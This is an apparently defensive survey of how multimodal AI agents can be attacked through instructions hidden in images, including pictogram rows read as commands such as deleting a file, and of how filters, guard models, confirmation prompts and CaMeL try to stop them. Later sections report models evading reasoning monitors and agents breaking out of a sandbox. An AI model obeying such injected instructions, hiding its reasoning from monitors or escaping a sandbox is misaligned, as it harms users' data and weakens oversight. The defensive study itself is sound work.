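Many image injections are written words, which OCR can extract for a text filter to check. How well this works depends heavily on the filter. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran OCR on images and screenshots from eight types of attack on web agents, then passed the text to five detectors. PromptArmor caught 29% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms, and its rates for two of the eight types were 76% and 78%. None of the other four detectors averaged more than 7%.

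The 29% average understates how well OCR works. Three of the eight groups relied on computed pixel changes rather than legible instructions, so a text detector would have little to find even with perfect OCR. Without these groups, PromptArmor's average rises to about 46%. It still caught none of the pop-up window attacks, even though those contained written instructions.

Preparing the image can help OCR find faint text. Du and colleagues' own detector runs OCR twice, once on the original image and once after inverting its nearly white areas. It then searches the extracted text for patterns such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link. With these text signals alone, the detector caught 49% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless images.

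Adding a simple visual signal raised detection to 66%, but also raised false alarms to 9%. The signal measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image and flags images with unusually little variation. Because it measures appearance rather than meaning, a few simple icons on a plain background might trigger it, but so might a harmless logo or diagram.

Text and image detectors also catch different written attacks. In *WAInjectBench*, PromptArmor detected 95.6% of the written instructions in one group of web-page attacks but only 0.9% of those in pop-ups, where extra text obscured the instruction. GPT-4o detected 75.5% of the pop-up attacks from screenshots.

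However, combining detectors increases false alarms. When the researchers flagged a passage if any of the five text detectors did, the false alarm rate on comments and issue reports was 2.48% per passage. With about 6.7 passages per page, and assuming independent errors, they estimated that 15.5% of harmless pages would contain at least one false alarm.

Guard models can be worse at detecting injections from a screenshot than from the page's text. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78.43 on its best-scoring text version of the pages to 37.53 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83.23 to 78.70. A multimodal detector built for the task reached an F1 of 93.32 on screenshots and wrongly flagged 6.08% of harmless pages. When an application has both the text and the image of a page, it makes sense to check both.

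OCR can also form part of a defence in the main model's input. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026), a study of written injections in images, found that OCR-based defences reduced attack success more consistently than the other simple defences tested, but not to near zero on every model. The study didn't test attacks adapted to these defences or measure how well OCR-based defences work against pictograms.

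## Input checks that interpret image and text together

To catch "print hello world" in a row of pictures, a check has to work out what the pictures mean together or detect some other trace of the instruction. The table lists five ways to try this and the kinds of attack image researchers tested them on, none of which was a row of pictograms.

| Check | What goes in | What it works out | Tested on |
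|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret, then screen | The image, then a sentence about it | Whether the image implies an instruction the user didn't ask for | Written words |
| Multimodal guard model | The image and the prompt | Whether the combination is unsafe | Photographs, generated pictures, written words |
| Consistency check | The image and altered copies | How much the answer, or the match between image and text, changes | Pixel perturbations |
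| Embedding distance | The image and a known text | How similar their vectors are | Written words |
| Activation detector | The protected model's internal vectors | Whether they resemble those of an attack | Pixel perturbations, written words |

### Interpreting the image, then screening the sentence

The most direct approach uses two models. The first has no tools. It receives the image and states any instruction that the pictures imply. For the printer, the wave and the globe, it should return "print hello world", and for a photo of a beach, it should return "none". The second model, a text classifier, compares the first model's output with the user's request and decides whether the main model may receive the image.

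The prompt has to direct the first model to state the implied meaning, since a literal caption only lists objects. The model may follow the pictured instruction instead of reporting it, and would then return a program instead of a sentence. That answer would be wrong, but the model has no tools with which to delete anything. The application should send the sentence only to the classifier, because the main model might follow the instruction more readily as text than as an image.

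The closest tested version is CMDCompare, which Lee and Choi built for written words in screenshots. It uses three model calls. In the first, a VLM scans a web page without being given the user's request and quotes any text that might be an instruction. The second reduces the quote to a single command. The third compares that command with the request and checks whether carrying it out would depart from what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for hotels sorted by price and a banner on the page says to enter a card number, the second call would produce "enter your card number" and the third should find a conflict.

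Lee and Choi tested whether a model's verdict changes when it should. They started with attacks the model had correctly flagged. In one test, they rewrote the user's request to ask for the exact command the model had quoted. In the other, they kept the request but replaced the text on the page with something the user would want. The model should find no conflict in either test, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which it found none.

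| Model | Request changed: ordinary prompt | Request changed: CMDCompare | Page changed: ordinary prompt | Page changed: CMDCompare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 99.9 | 98.7 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.7 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.2 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.8 | 99.3 | 46.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.9 | 91.2 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

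Separating the steps helped Llama 4 Scout most when the request changed. It quoted the right text 91.3% of the time but was poor at relating that text to the request. Gemma 3 quoted the right text only 42.5% of the time, and the comparison step couldn't correct a wrong quote. Nor would it correct a misread pictogram, and the first step is harder with pictograms because the model has to decode a sentence instead of copying one.

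A model can also reach a correct verdict from the wrong evidence. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-8B ranked attacks above harmless pages almost equally well, but Qwen both flagged the attack and marked roughly the right place on the page in 42.6% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Llama. If an interpreter has to write out the implied sentence, a reviewer can at least compare that sentence with the picture.

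The answer "none" is harder to review, because it can mean that the image contains no instruction or that the model failed to decode one. Asking the model for its three most likely readings could help, since models sometimes consider the right reading and then drop it. It would also produce more false alarms, because the third reading of some harmless pictures sounds like a command.

### How ECSO uses captions

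Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, also convert images to text, but at a different point. Their method, ECSO, needs no extra model or training, and works in four steps:

1. The model answers the user's request with the image present.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image with the user's request in view.
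4. The model answers again from the request and the caption, without the image.

The method relies on models refusing harmful requests more reliably when no image is present. On a set of harmful text requests paired with harmless images, four of five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, while all five did so nearly 100% of the time without the images. Models were also better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. LLaVA-1.5, for example, judged its own answers correctly more than 95% of the time.

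ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmless answers from 85.0% to 95.4% for generated pictures of harmful subjects. For images of harmful written phrases, the rate rose to 90.3%. The paper gives the starting rate for these images as 31.7%, but its figures for the eight categories average 48.1%, which is consistent with the reported gain of 42.2 percentage points.

ECSO tests for harmful content, so it would probably do little about a harmless-looking command from the wrong person. A "hello world" program would pass the second step, so the model would never write the caption. If the model had tools, the application would also have to hold back any tool call in the first answer until the model had judged it.

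*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this difference in tests of ECSO against images with small computed pixel changes. With one limit on the size of those changes, ECSO cut the success rate of attacks that sought harmful answers from 82.73% to 9.09%. With the same limit, it cut the success rate only from 100% to 99.09% for attacks that made the model write an email function call containing the user's query. Such a call looks harmless unless the judge considers whether the user wanted to send an email.

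ECSO also took 8.87 seconds per input in that study, compared with 3.28 seconds for the unprotected model. The added time in practice would depend on how often the second step finds a harmful answer, because only those cases need a caption and a second answer.

### Multimodal guard models

Multimodal guard models judge the image and the prompt together, and often name a category of harm. Current examples include Meta's Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters), NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-CS (4 billion), and the GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard families (3 or 7 billion). *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares its own guard model with all of these.

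Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Omni-UBench*, testing seven general models and eight dedicated guards on nearly 184,000 inputs covering text, images, audio and video. The comparison is only partly independent because the researchers trained three of the guards themselves.

The test most relevant to rebuses pairs an image and a text that are each safe alone but unsafe together. The 15 models caught an average of 39% of these pairs and 43% of harmful requests that an attacker had disguised and written inside images. A model can achieve a high detection rate by flagging nearly everything, so the table also includes three kinds of false alarm. All figures are percentages.

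| Model | Jointly unsafe pairs caught | Ordinary image questions flagged | Harmless images with suspicious wording flagged | Blank images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73 | 21 | 74 | 0 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MultiGuard | 51 | 0 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 69 | 93 | 79 | 99 |

Qwen2.5-Omni caught 69% of the unsafe pairs, but it also flagged 93% of ordinary image questions. OmniGuard had few false alarms but missed 92% of the unsafe pairs. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, two general models without guard training, best balanced catching unsafe pairs with avoiding false alarms.

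To test whether suspicious wording causes false alarms, the researchers paired ordinary images with phrases common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity in the picture. An honest user could ask this about an assembly diagram. Gemini flagged 37% of these harmless pairs, so its 2% false alarm rate on ordinary questions may understate how often it would flag questions about manuals.

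Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, which raised its score for catching jailbreaks by 21.2 points out of 100. The training also lowered its score for avoiding false alarms on suspicious wording and blank inputs by 12.4 points.

These guards also check whether content is harmful, rather than whether the user authorised an instruction. Omni-UBench uses ten categories, such as fraud, hate speech and physical harm, and "delete the file" doesn't clearly fit any of them. *PGuard* (2026), another recent guard model, has a similar focus. Its tests cover harmful content, jailbreaks and needless refusals, and its three sets of harmless image inputs come from general work on image description and question answering. A developer would have to give a guard the user's request and the source of the image, and ask whether the image contains an instruction that the user didn't authorise.

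One detector, *MPIDetector* (2026), prompts a general VLM to check for injections by assessing an image's visual noise separately from its meaning. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 499 of 500 images from WebInject, an attack that uses pixel perturbations, and none of 500 harmless images. A row of clean icons has no such noise, so the detector would have to rely on the part of its prompt about meaning. The WebInject result doesn't show how well that part works by itself.

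### Comparing behaviour with and without the image

A consistency check can work without decoding the image. In a simple version, the application runs the main model once with the image and once with a blank one, then compares the actions the model proposes. If the user asked for a summary and the model proposes deleting a file only in the first run, the image probably caused it. A blank image makes a better comparison than no image, since attaching any image can change how often a model refuses.

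One check runs the model with and without the image and compares the actions it chooses. The application has to compare actions rather than wording because an image should normally change the answer. The comparison can't show whether the user wanted the agent to act on the image. The check also roughly doubles the cost of running the model, and the application must hold back every tool call until both runs finish.

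JailGuard, an earlier method, makes altered copies of an input and measures how much the model's answers differ, since small alterations should disrupt a fragile attack more than an ordinary request. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested it on attacks that perturb pixels. It detected 94.00% of attacks when GPT-4V was the protected model, but only 32.25% with InstructBLIP, because the method relies on the model refusing some of the altered copies. It also took eight to nine times as long as running the model alone.

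Large, simple pictures would probably still be recognizable after small alterations. If the model interprets the printer, the wave and the globe the same way in every altered copy, its answers won't differ and JailGuard will have nothing to detect. Removing one picture at a time might work better because it should change the sentence the pictures spell out, but removing an icon from a harmless row should change its meaning too.

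### Measuring how well image and text match

Xu and colleagues developed CIDER to compare the image directly with the prompt. It targets attacks that compute small pixel changes to help a harmful request succeed. The researchers found that these changes move the image's vector closer to the request's vector. Removing noise from the image should partly reverse that movement, and it should shift an ordinary image's vector less.

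CIDER runs a denoising program for 350 steps and checks the image every 50 steps. It flags the image if, at any check k:

cos(t, v₀) − cos(t, vₖ) > τ

Here t is the prompt's vector, v₀ is the original image's vector and vₖ is the image's vector after k denoising steps. The cosine measures similarity, and τ is the threshold. For example, if the similarity falls from 0.20 to 0.14, the drop of 0.06 exceeds a threshold of 0.03, so the image would be flagged. The researchers set τ so that 95% of clean images would pass.

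CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 attack pairs and added about one second per input. But it also lowered scores on an ordinary VLM benchmark by about 30%. If it refused questions at random and each refusal scored zero, a 5% false alarm rate would lower scores by only about 5%. The larger drop may have occurred because the researchers chose the threshold using clean images and harmful requests, whereas the benchmark consists of ordinary questions. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a separate comparison of attacks and defences, also found that CIDER and JailGuard made models less useful for regular tasks.

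CIDER's effectiveness also depends on the size of the pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced attack success from 82.73% to 17.27% when the changes were small, but only from 97.27% to 94.55% when the attacker could change pixels without limit. In their set-up, CIDER took 8.78 seconds per input, about 5.5 seconds more than the unprotected model.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that CIDER also struggles with attacks that split their meaning between image and text. These attacks are somewhat closer to a rebus than pixel noise is, but they don't test how CIDER handles pictograms. A clean drawing of a printer contains no computed noise, so denoising should hardly change its similarity to the prompt. CIDER would then let the picture row through for the same reason it lets most photographs through.

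### Embedding distance

Cisco's researchers used image and text vectors for a different purpose. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful prompts into images of written words at twelve font sizes. They then measured the distance between each image's vector and the vector of the same prompt as text:

d = ‖v − t‖

Both vectors have length 1, so d² = 2 − 2 cos(v, t). A distance of 0 means the vectors are identical, and a distance of about 1.41 means they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 (a cosine similarity of about 0.20) for 6-pixel type to 1.090 (about 0.41) for 28-pixel type.

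Attacks succeeded more often at font sizes where the distance was smaller. Across four VLMs and two embedding models, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers also rotated, blurred or otherwise altered images at one font size, and found strong correlations for all but GPT-4o with the second embedding model. That correlation was −0.63, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

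Each correlation compares averages for ten or twelve viewing conditions, not individual images, so it shows that legible text tends to succeed more often than illegible text, but not that distance can separate hostile images from harmless ones. In the same study, prompts from the attack method with the smallest average distance, 1.07, never succeeded as images against GPT-4o, while those from another method, with an average distance of 1.12, succeeded 38.4% of the time.

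A defender also doesn't know which text to compare an image with. In Cisco's own account of the work, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that measuring how close an image is to known prompt injections could help flag risky images. They present this as a low-computation way to decide which images need more attention, not as a replacement for safety training. An application would compute one vector per image and compare it with a stored list, which takes much less computation than running another VLM.

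For a row of pictures, the stored list would need to include something close to "print hello world". Even then, an embedding model trained on captions might place the row closer to "three black icons" than to the command. The Cisco study doesn't report a detection rate or a false alarm rate for individual images, and all its images contained written words. A defender who wanted to use embedding distance to detect pictogram instructions would have to measure both rates.

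### Detectors inside the model

Activation detectors examine the vectors that a model computes while processing an input. If the protected model has decoded the row of pictures into a sentence, those vectors should contain some trace of the sentence, even if a separate checker would have missed it. Reading the vectors requires access to the model's internals, which API customers normally don't have.

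MultiGuard is a small classifier trained on such vectors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it caught every harmful request disguised in an image, while the average model caught 43%. It flagged none of the ordinary image questions. But it flagged 79% of blank images and 84% of harmless images with suspicious wording, so it may have learned to recognise the wording that usually accompanies attacks. If so, its perfect score doesn't show that it can detect a hidden sentence.

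Zhang and colleagues used internal measurements to weaken an attack rather than to flag it. They found that pixel attacks often depend on a few visual tokens. Their method gives each token a score:

sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖‖

The vector eⱼ represents visual token j, and h₁ is the model's last internal vector before it produces the first word of its answer. The score measures how much a small change to the token would alter the length of h₁. The method blanks out the 5% of tokens with the highest scores before the model answers.

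This reduced the average attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 2% on each of three models, across five kinds of pixel-based injection. It added only 0.22 seconds per input. Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded up to 19.09% of the time with smaller pixel changes and up to 31.82% with larger ones. According to the main text, the method hardly affects ordinary performance, but a standard benchmark score in an appendix drops from 62.3 to 56.8.

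A row of icons spreads its meaning across more visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, 5% of the 576 visual tokens is about 29, while the printer icon alone can cover 64 patches. Blanking the 29 highest-scoring tokens might therefore leave each picture recognisable. A detector for pictograms would instead need to learn how the model represents a command decoded from pictures. Researchers could train one only after collecting many rows that the model decodes correctly.

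### When the checker is weaker than the model it protects

Developers usually want a checker to be small, because it has to process every image. But a small checker may fail to decode a row that the main model reads easily. The checker then returns "safe" or "none", and the main model receives the instruction.

The scores from *Puzzled by Puzzles*, 54.6% for o3 and 18.8% for GPT-4o, give a sense of how large this gap could be. Suppose GPT-4o is the checker and o3 is the protected model. In the best case for the defender, every puzzle that GPT-4o solved is one that o3 also solved. GPT-4o would still miss this share of the puzzles that o3 solved:

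1 − 18.8 / 54.6 ≈ 66%

If the two models solved partly different puzzles, GPT-4o would miss even more of them. These are puzzles rather than commands, and a checker's prompt might narrow the gap by telling the model to look for a hidden sentence. But the guard models in SafeAtlas-VL's comparison have only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and small open models have done very poorly on every rebus benchmark that includes them.

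Using the main model as the checker, in a separate call without tools, removes much of this gap. The extra call takes about as much compute as processing the image a second time, and the two calls can still produce different readings. The checker must also receive the same image, at the same size and crop.

A checker can also flag a row that it can decode but the main model can't. The warning is still useful if the developer plans to upgrade the main model, but it adds flags on images that would have done no harm.

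### Why most flags would be false

Rows of icons are common in ordinary images. Care labels use them for washing instructions, furniture manuals use them for assembly steps, and a screenshot of a word processor may show a printer, scissors and a trash can side by side. Some of these rows are instructions, so a checker that decodes them correctly will still find a command. It must also determine whether the command is meant for the agent or for someone else, such as the owner of a shirt with a care label.

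Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives one million images, of which 100 are hostile. A check detects 95% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

Hostile images flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless images flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of flags that are correct: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A person reviewing the 10,094 flagged images at one minute each would need about 168 hours to find the 95 attacks. Blocking every flagged image instead would stop about 105 harmless images for each attack.

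For half the flags to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only 95 harmless images, or about one in 10,500. Small tests can't establish such a low rate. MPIDetector raised no false alarms on 500 harmless images, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or about 6,000 false alarms per million images. The 500 images also came from a yoga dataset and public repositories, so they may contain few rows of icons.

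A second check can examine only the images the first check flags, so it is practical to use a larger model and give it more context, such as the user's request and who supplied the image. If the second check confirms 90% of the hostile images it receives, the combined result depends heavily on how many of the first check's false alarms it also confirms.

| Checks | Hostile images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Correct flags |
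|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Second check confirms 2% of false alarms | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |
| Second check confirms 20% of false alarms | 85.5 | 2,000 | 4.1% |

The less favourable case is plausible, because the two checks may make the same mistakes. If the first model wrongly flags a care label, the second is more likely to wrongly flag that label than an average image. A developer should therefore measure the second check's false alarm rate on images that the first one flagged, not on a fresh sample of ordinary photos.

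The second check also can't catch the five hostile images that the first one passed. If the first check is a small model that rarely decodes pictograms, its 95% detection rate won't apply to picture rows, and most of them will never reach the stronger model used for the second check.

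## Checks on outputs and actions

Unlike an input check, an output check can leave the decoding to the main model and examine the result. If an agent reads a trash can and a document as an order, the application receives something like this:

delete_file(path="notes.txt")

The line names an operation and a file, so a simple rule can block it. The same rule works for every picture that leads to this call, including pictures nobody has thought of yet. Different images can produce the same output, which was a weakness for OCR filters but helps the defender here.

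A check on tool calls also catches misreadings. If the pictures mean "print the file" and the model reads "send the file", the application receives a request to send, which it can check. If the model only describes a care label, it makes no tool call, so the label can't cause a false alarm.

This advantage shrinks when an agent works with a mouse and keyboard. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule based only on the click's coordinates can't distinguish these actions.

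### NVIDIA's recommendations

NVIDIA also concludes that defenders should concentrate on outputs. It recommends that applications evaluate each response for safety, intent and consequences before using it to run code, open files or change a system, and that they require explicit confirmation for sensitive actions. It also recommends runtime monitoring, rate limits and a way to roll changes back. It advises developers to interpret what an output means instead of searching it for keywords, and to keep adjusting their defences using red-team results and usage data.

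The post reports no tests of these measures, and some have clear limits even in theory. A rate limit would slow an agent that tried to delete a thousand files, but it wouldn't prevent the first deletion. Rollback can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read.

Other researchers have measured the effects of output classifiers and of rules about where data came from, but there is much less evidence on how well confirmation works.

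### Screening generated text

Azulay and colleagues tested a text classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on models' answers to harmful requests conveyed through pictures. It flagged most of the answers that complied and rarely flagged refusals. With only 0.6 billion parameters, the classifier would probably do very poorly at picture puzzles, but it didn't need to solve any because the harmful answers were in plain text.

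The classifier missed some compliant answers, which the researchers attribute partly to its size and partly to errors in their own labels. Their comparison covers only compliant answers and refusals, so it gives little information about false alarms. A developer would need to know how often the classifier flags ordinary summaries, recipes and code.

Azulay and colleagues also cite Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, as evidence that trained classifiers can accurately detect unsafe outputs. Such classifiers check the answer, so they don't depend on whether the request arrived as text or an image.

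Like input guard models, however, these classifiers screen for harmful content, so they would need the user's request to recognise an unauthorised deletion. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to delete notes.txt, even a model that never receives the picture could easily detect the mismatch.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to detect this mismatch. A detector called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the agent still tries to delete a file, for example, the instruction probably came from the page. The method is hard to use on a live desktop because it is hard to infer the task from clicks, and the application generally can't recreate the same desktop for the second run.

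Any check that relies on a model's judgement will miss some attacks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that 99% detection is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If each new picture had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50.02%).

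### Monitoring the model's reasoning

A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning could stop the agent before it calls a tool. In NVIDIA's demonstrations, the "Deciphering image puzzles" label would have shown the monitor that the model was solving a puzzle.

The monitor would have to distinguish decoding an instruction from obeying it. A model that resists the instruction might write, "The icons mean 'delete the file', but the user only wants a summary." A monitor that searched for "delete the file" would flag this response even though the model behaved correctly.

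Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable signal. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's system card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* defines monitorability as how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains about its misbehaviour.

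OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether Astra could control its written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra produced only tool calls, so a reasoning monitor would have had no reasoning to read.

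OpenAI cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Astra can't yet hide its methods consistently on more complicated problems. But the trend seems to be continuing. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

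These tests check whether a model's reasoning reveals its own misbehaviour. They don't show that an agent that mistakenly followed instructions in a picture would also conceal it, though an attacker could inject an instruction to do so. With pictograms, a more likely problem is that the model writes too little of its reasoning. It might recognise the trash can and the document immediately and call the tool without writing "delete the file".

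An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by Inc. Russia, found that newer models increasingly solve complex tasks without detailed intermediate notes. The researchers attribute this partly to training methods, architecture and efforts to save computation. They recommend checking actions, results and internal processes as well as written reasoning. For picture instructions, suspicious written reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but an agent whose reasoning looks clean still needs the other checks.

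### Limiting what the agent can do

The simplest way to stop an agent from deleting files is to give it no means of doing so. This applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises web pages needs only to fetch pages and return text. If it has no deletion tool or terminal, it cannot carry out "delete the file", even if it decodes that instruction from an image.

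*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, because the researchers think the added security is worth the loss of usefulness.

A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the user's files and systems. If the agent deletes a file there, it deletes only a copy. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a technical note from SentinelAI, points out that a sandbox doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted functions. If the agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it email private data.

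Sandboxes can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, as Bensinger recounts. A sandbox will probably limit the damage an agent does, but it doesn't justify giving the agent permissions it doesn't need.

### Asking the user first

Some agents need dangerous tools. An assistant that tidies folders, for example, has to delete files, so its developer can't remove the deletion tool. The application can instead ask the user to approve each deletion.

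A confirmation question should state the action and the user's original request, as in "Delete notes.txt? You asked for a summary of a web page." The user can then see that the two don't match. A generic question such as "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the user almost no information. The application should generate the question from the tool call, because if the model writes it, an injected instruction could influence the description as well as the action.

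Asking users for confirmation prevents only the unwanted actions they refuse. Without confirmation, the hypothetical agent carries out an unwanted action on about 33 of 1,000 page visits. If users mistakenly approved 30% of those actions, about 10 would still go ahead.

That 30% could easily be higher. Willison explains that people who constantly receive approval requests risk approving everything, and that even careful people make mistakes. He gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Hostile requests are also rare, which makes them harder to notice. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile, the user will face a hostile request about once every 250 days.

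Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk so that the system asks for confirmation less often. Reading public data would need only a basic check of where the data came from. Moving a file within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data were involved. Sending an email or transferring money would need stronger approval, with more than one form of authentication.

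They claim that similar schemes preserve more than 90% of legitimate workflows and block every simulated attack, but the source they cite is a guide to access control, not a test of AI agents. Neither they nor Willison give a measured rate of mistaken approvals, so it is unclear how much protection confirmation provides after months of use.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits an agent according to the source of its data. It builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two language models. An agent with CaMeL works like this:

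1. A privileged model receives the user's request but no web pages, emails or other untrusted material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted material, the interpreter passes that material to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a summary or a date.
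4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy.

The first three steps fix the agent's sequence of actions, but they don't protect the details of each action. Willison quotes an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes could replace the address, and the agent would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

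The labels in the fourth step address this problem. In simplified notation, if the interpreter computes a value z from x and y, then:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

So z carries the labels of everything that went into it. A policy for deleting files could be:

allow delete_file(path) only if sources(path) ⊆ {user}

The second line requires the file name to come only from the user. For the email to Bob, a policy could let the agent send to known addresses and ask the user about any others, so the user gets fewer questions than if every email needed approval.

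None of these checks requires decoding the image. An image from a web page is labeled "web page" whether it shows a beach, laundry symbols or a trash can next to a document.

The labels have to be correct, though. CaMeL treats the user's own request as trustworthy, which causes a problem when the user uploads a picture from somebody else, such as a row of icons. Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for uploaded files, so that a policy can stop their contents from triggering irreversible actions without specific permission.

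### A deletion request on a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an icon of a trash can next to an icon of a document. The agent can read pages and delete files, and the user has notes.txt open. The model reads the icons as "delete the file". The icons don't name a file, so the model chooses notes.txt because it is open. The table shows how three versions of the agent handle this request.

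| Stage | Unrestricted | With confirmation | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that receives the picture | One that can call tools | One that can call tools | Quarantined model without tools |
| Proposed deletion | notes.txt | notes.txt | None |
| Application's response | Deletes the file | Asks the user | Shows the summary |
| Remaining risk | The file is already gone | The user approves by mistake | The summary is misleading |

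With the unrestricted agent, the user may receive a good summary and not discover the missing file until much later. In the second version, the outcome depends on whether the user reads the question.

With CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan before any model receives the page. It might look like this:

```
page = read_page(url)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show(summary)
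```

The quarantined model may decode the icons and try to follow them, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. That text cannot add a fourth line that deletes a file.

The result is less clear-cut if the user asks the agent to delete whichever file the page lists as out of date. The plan then has to take the file name from the page, and a picture could influence which name the quarantined model returns. Because the name is labeled "web page", the policy above would block the deletion even if the name were correct. A more flexible policy would ask the user, so the developer has to choose between failing a legitimate task and relying on the user to notice a wrong name.

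### Security results and lost utility

According to a summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller put its task completion rate at 67%, but they cite a different paper for CaMeL, so the figure warrants some caution. It also means little without the same agent's score without CaMeL.

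In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison. They adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to two to four others. They tested each model on 949 attack cases, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and finally with multi-CaMeL, their extension of it. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

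| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so these results measure only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance. They warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero without CaMeL may reflect the benchmark's attacks. They add that stronger attacks adapted to the target have succeeded against every frontier model in earlier large-scale tests.

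The defenses made the agents considerably less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points across all five models, but by less than 1 point for those two.

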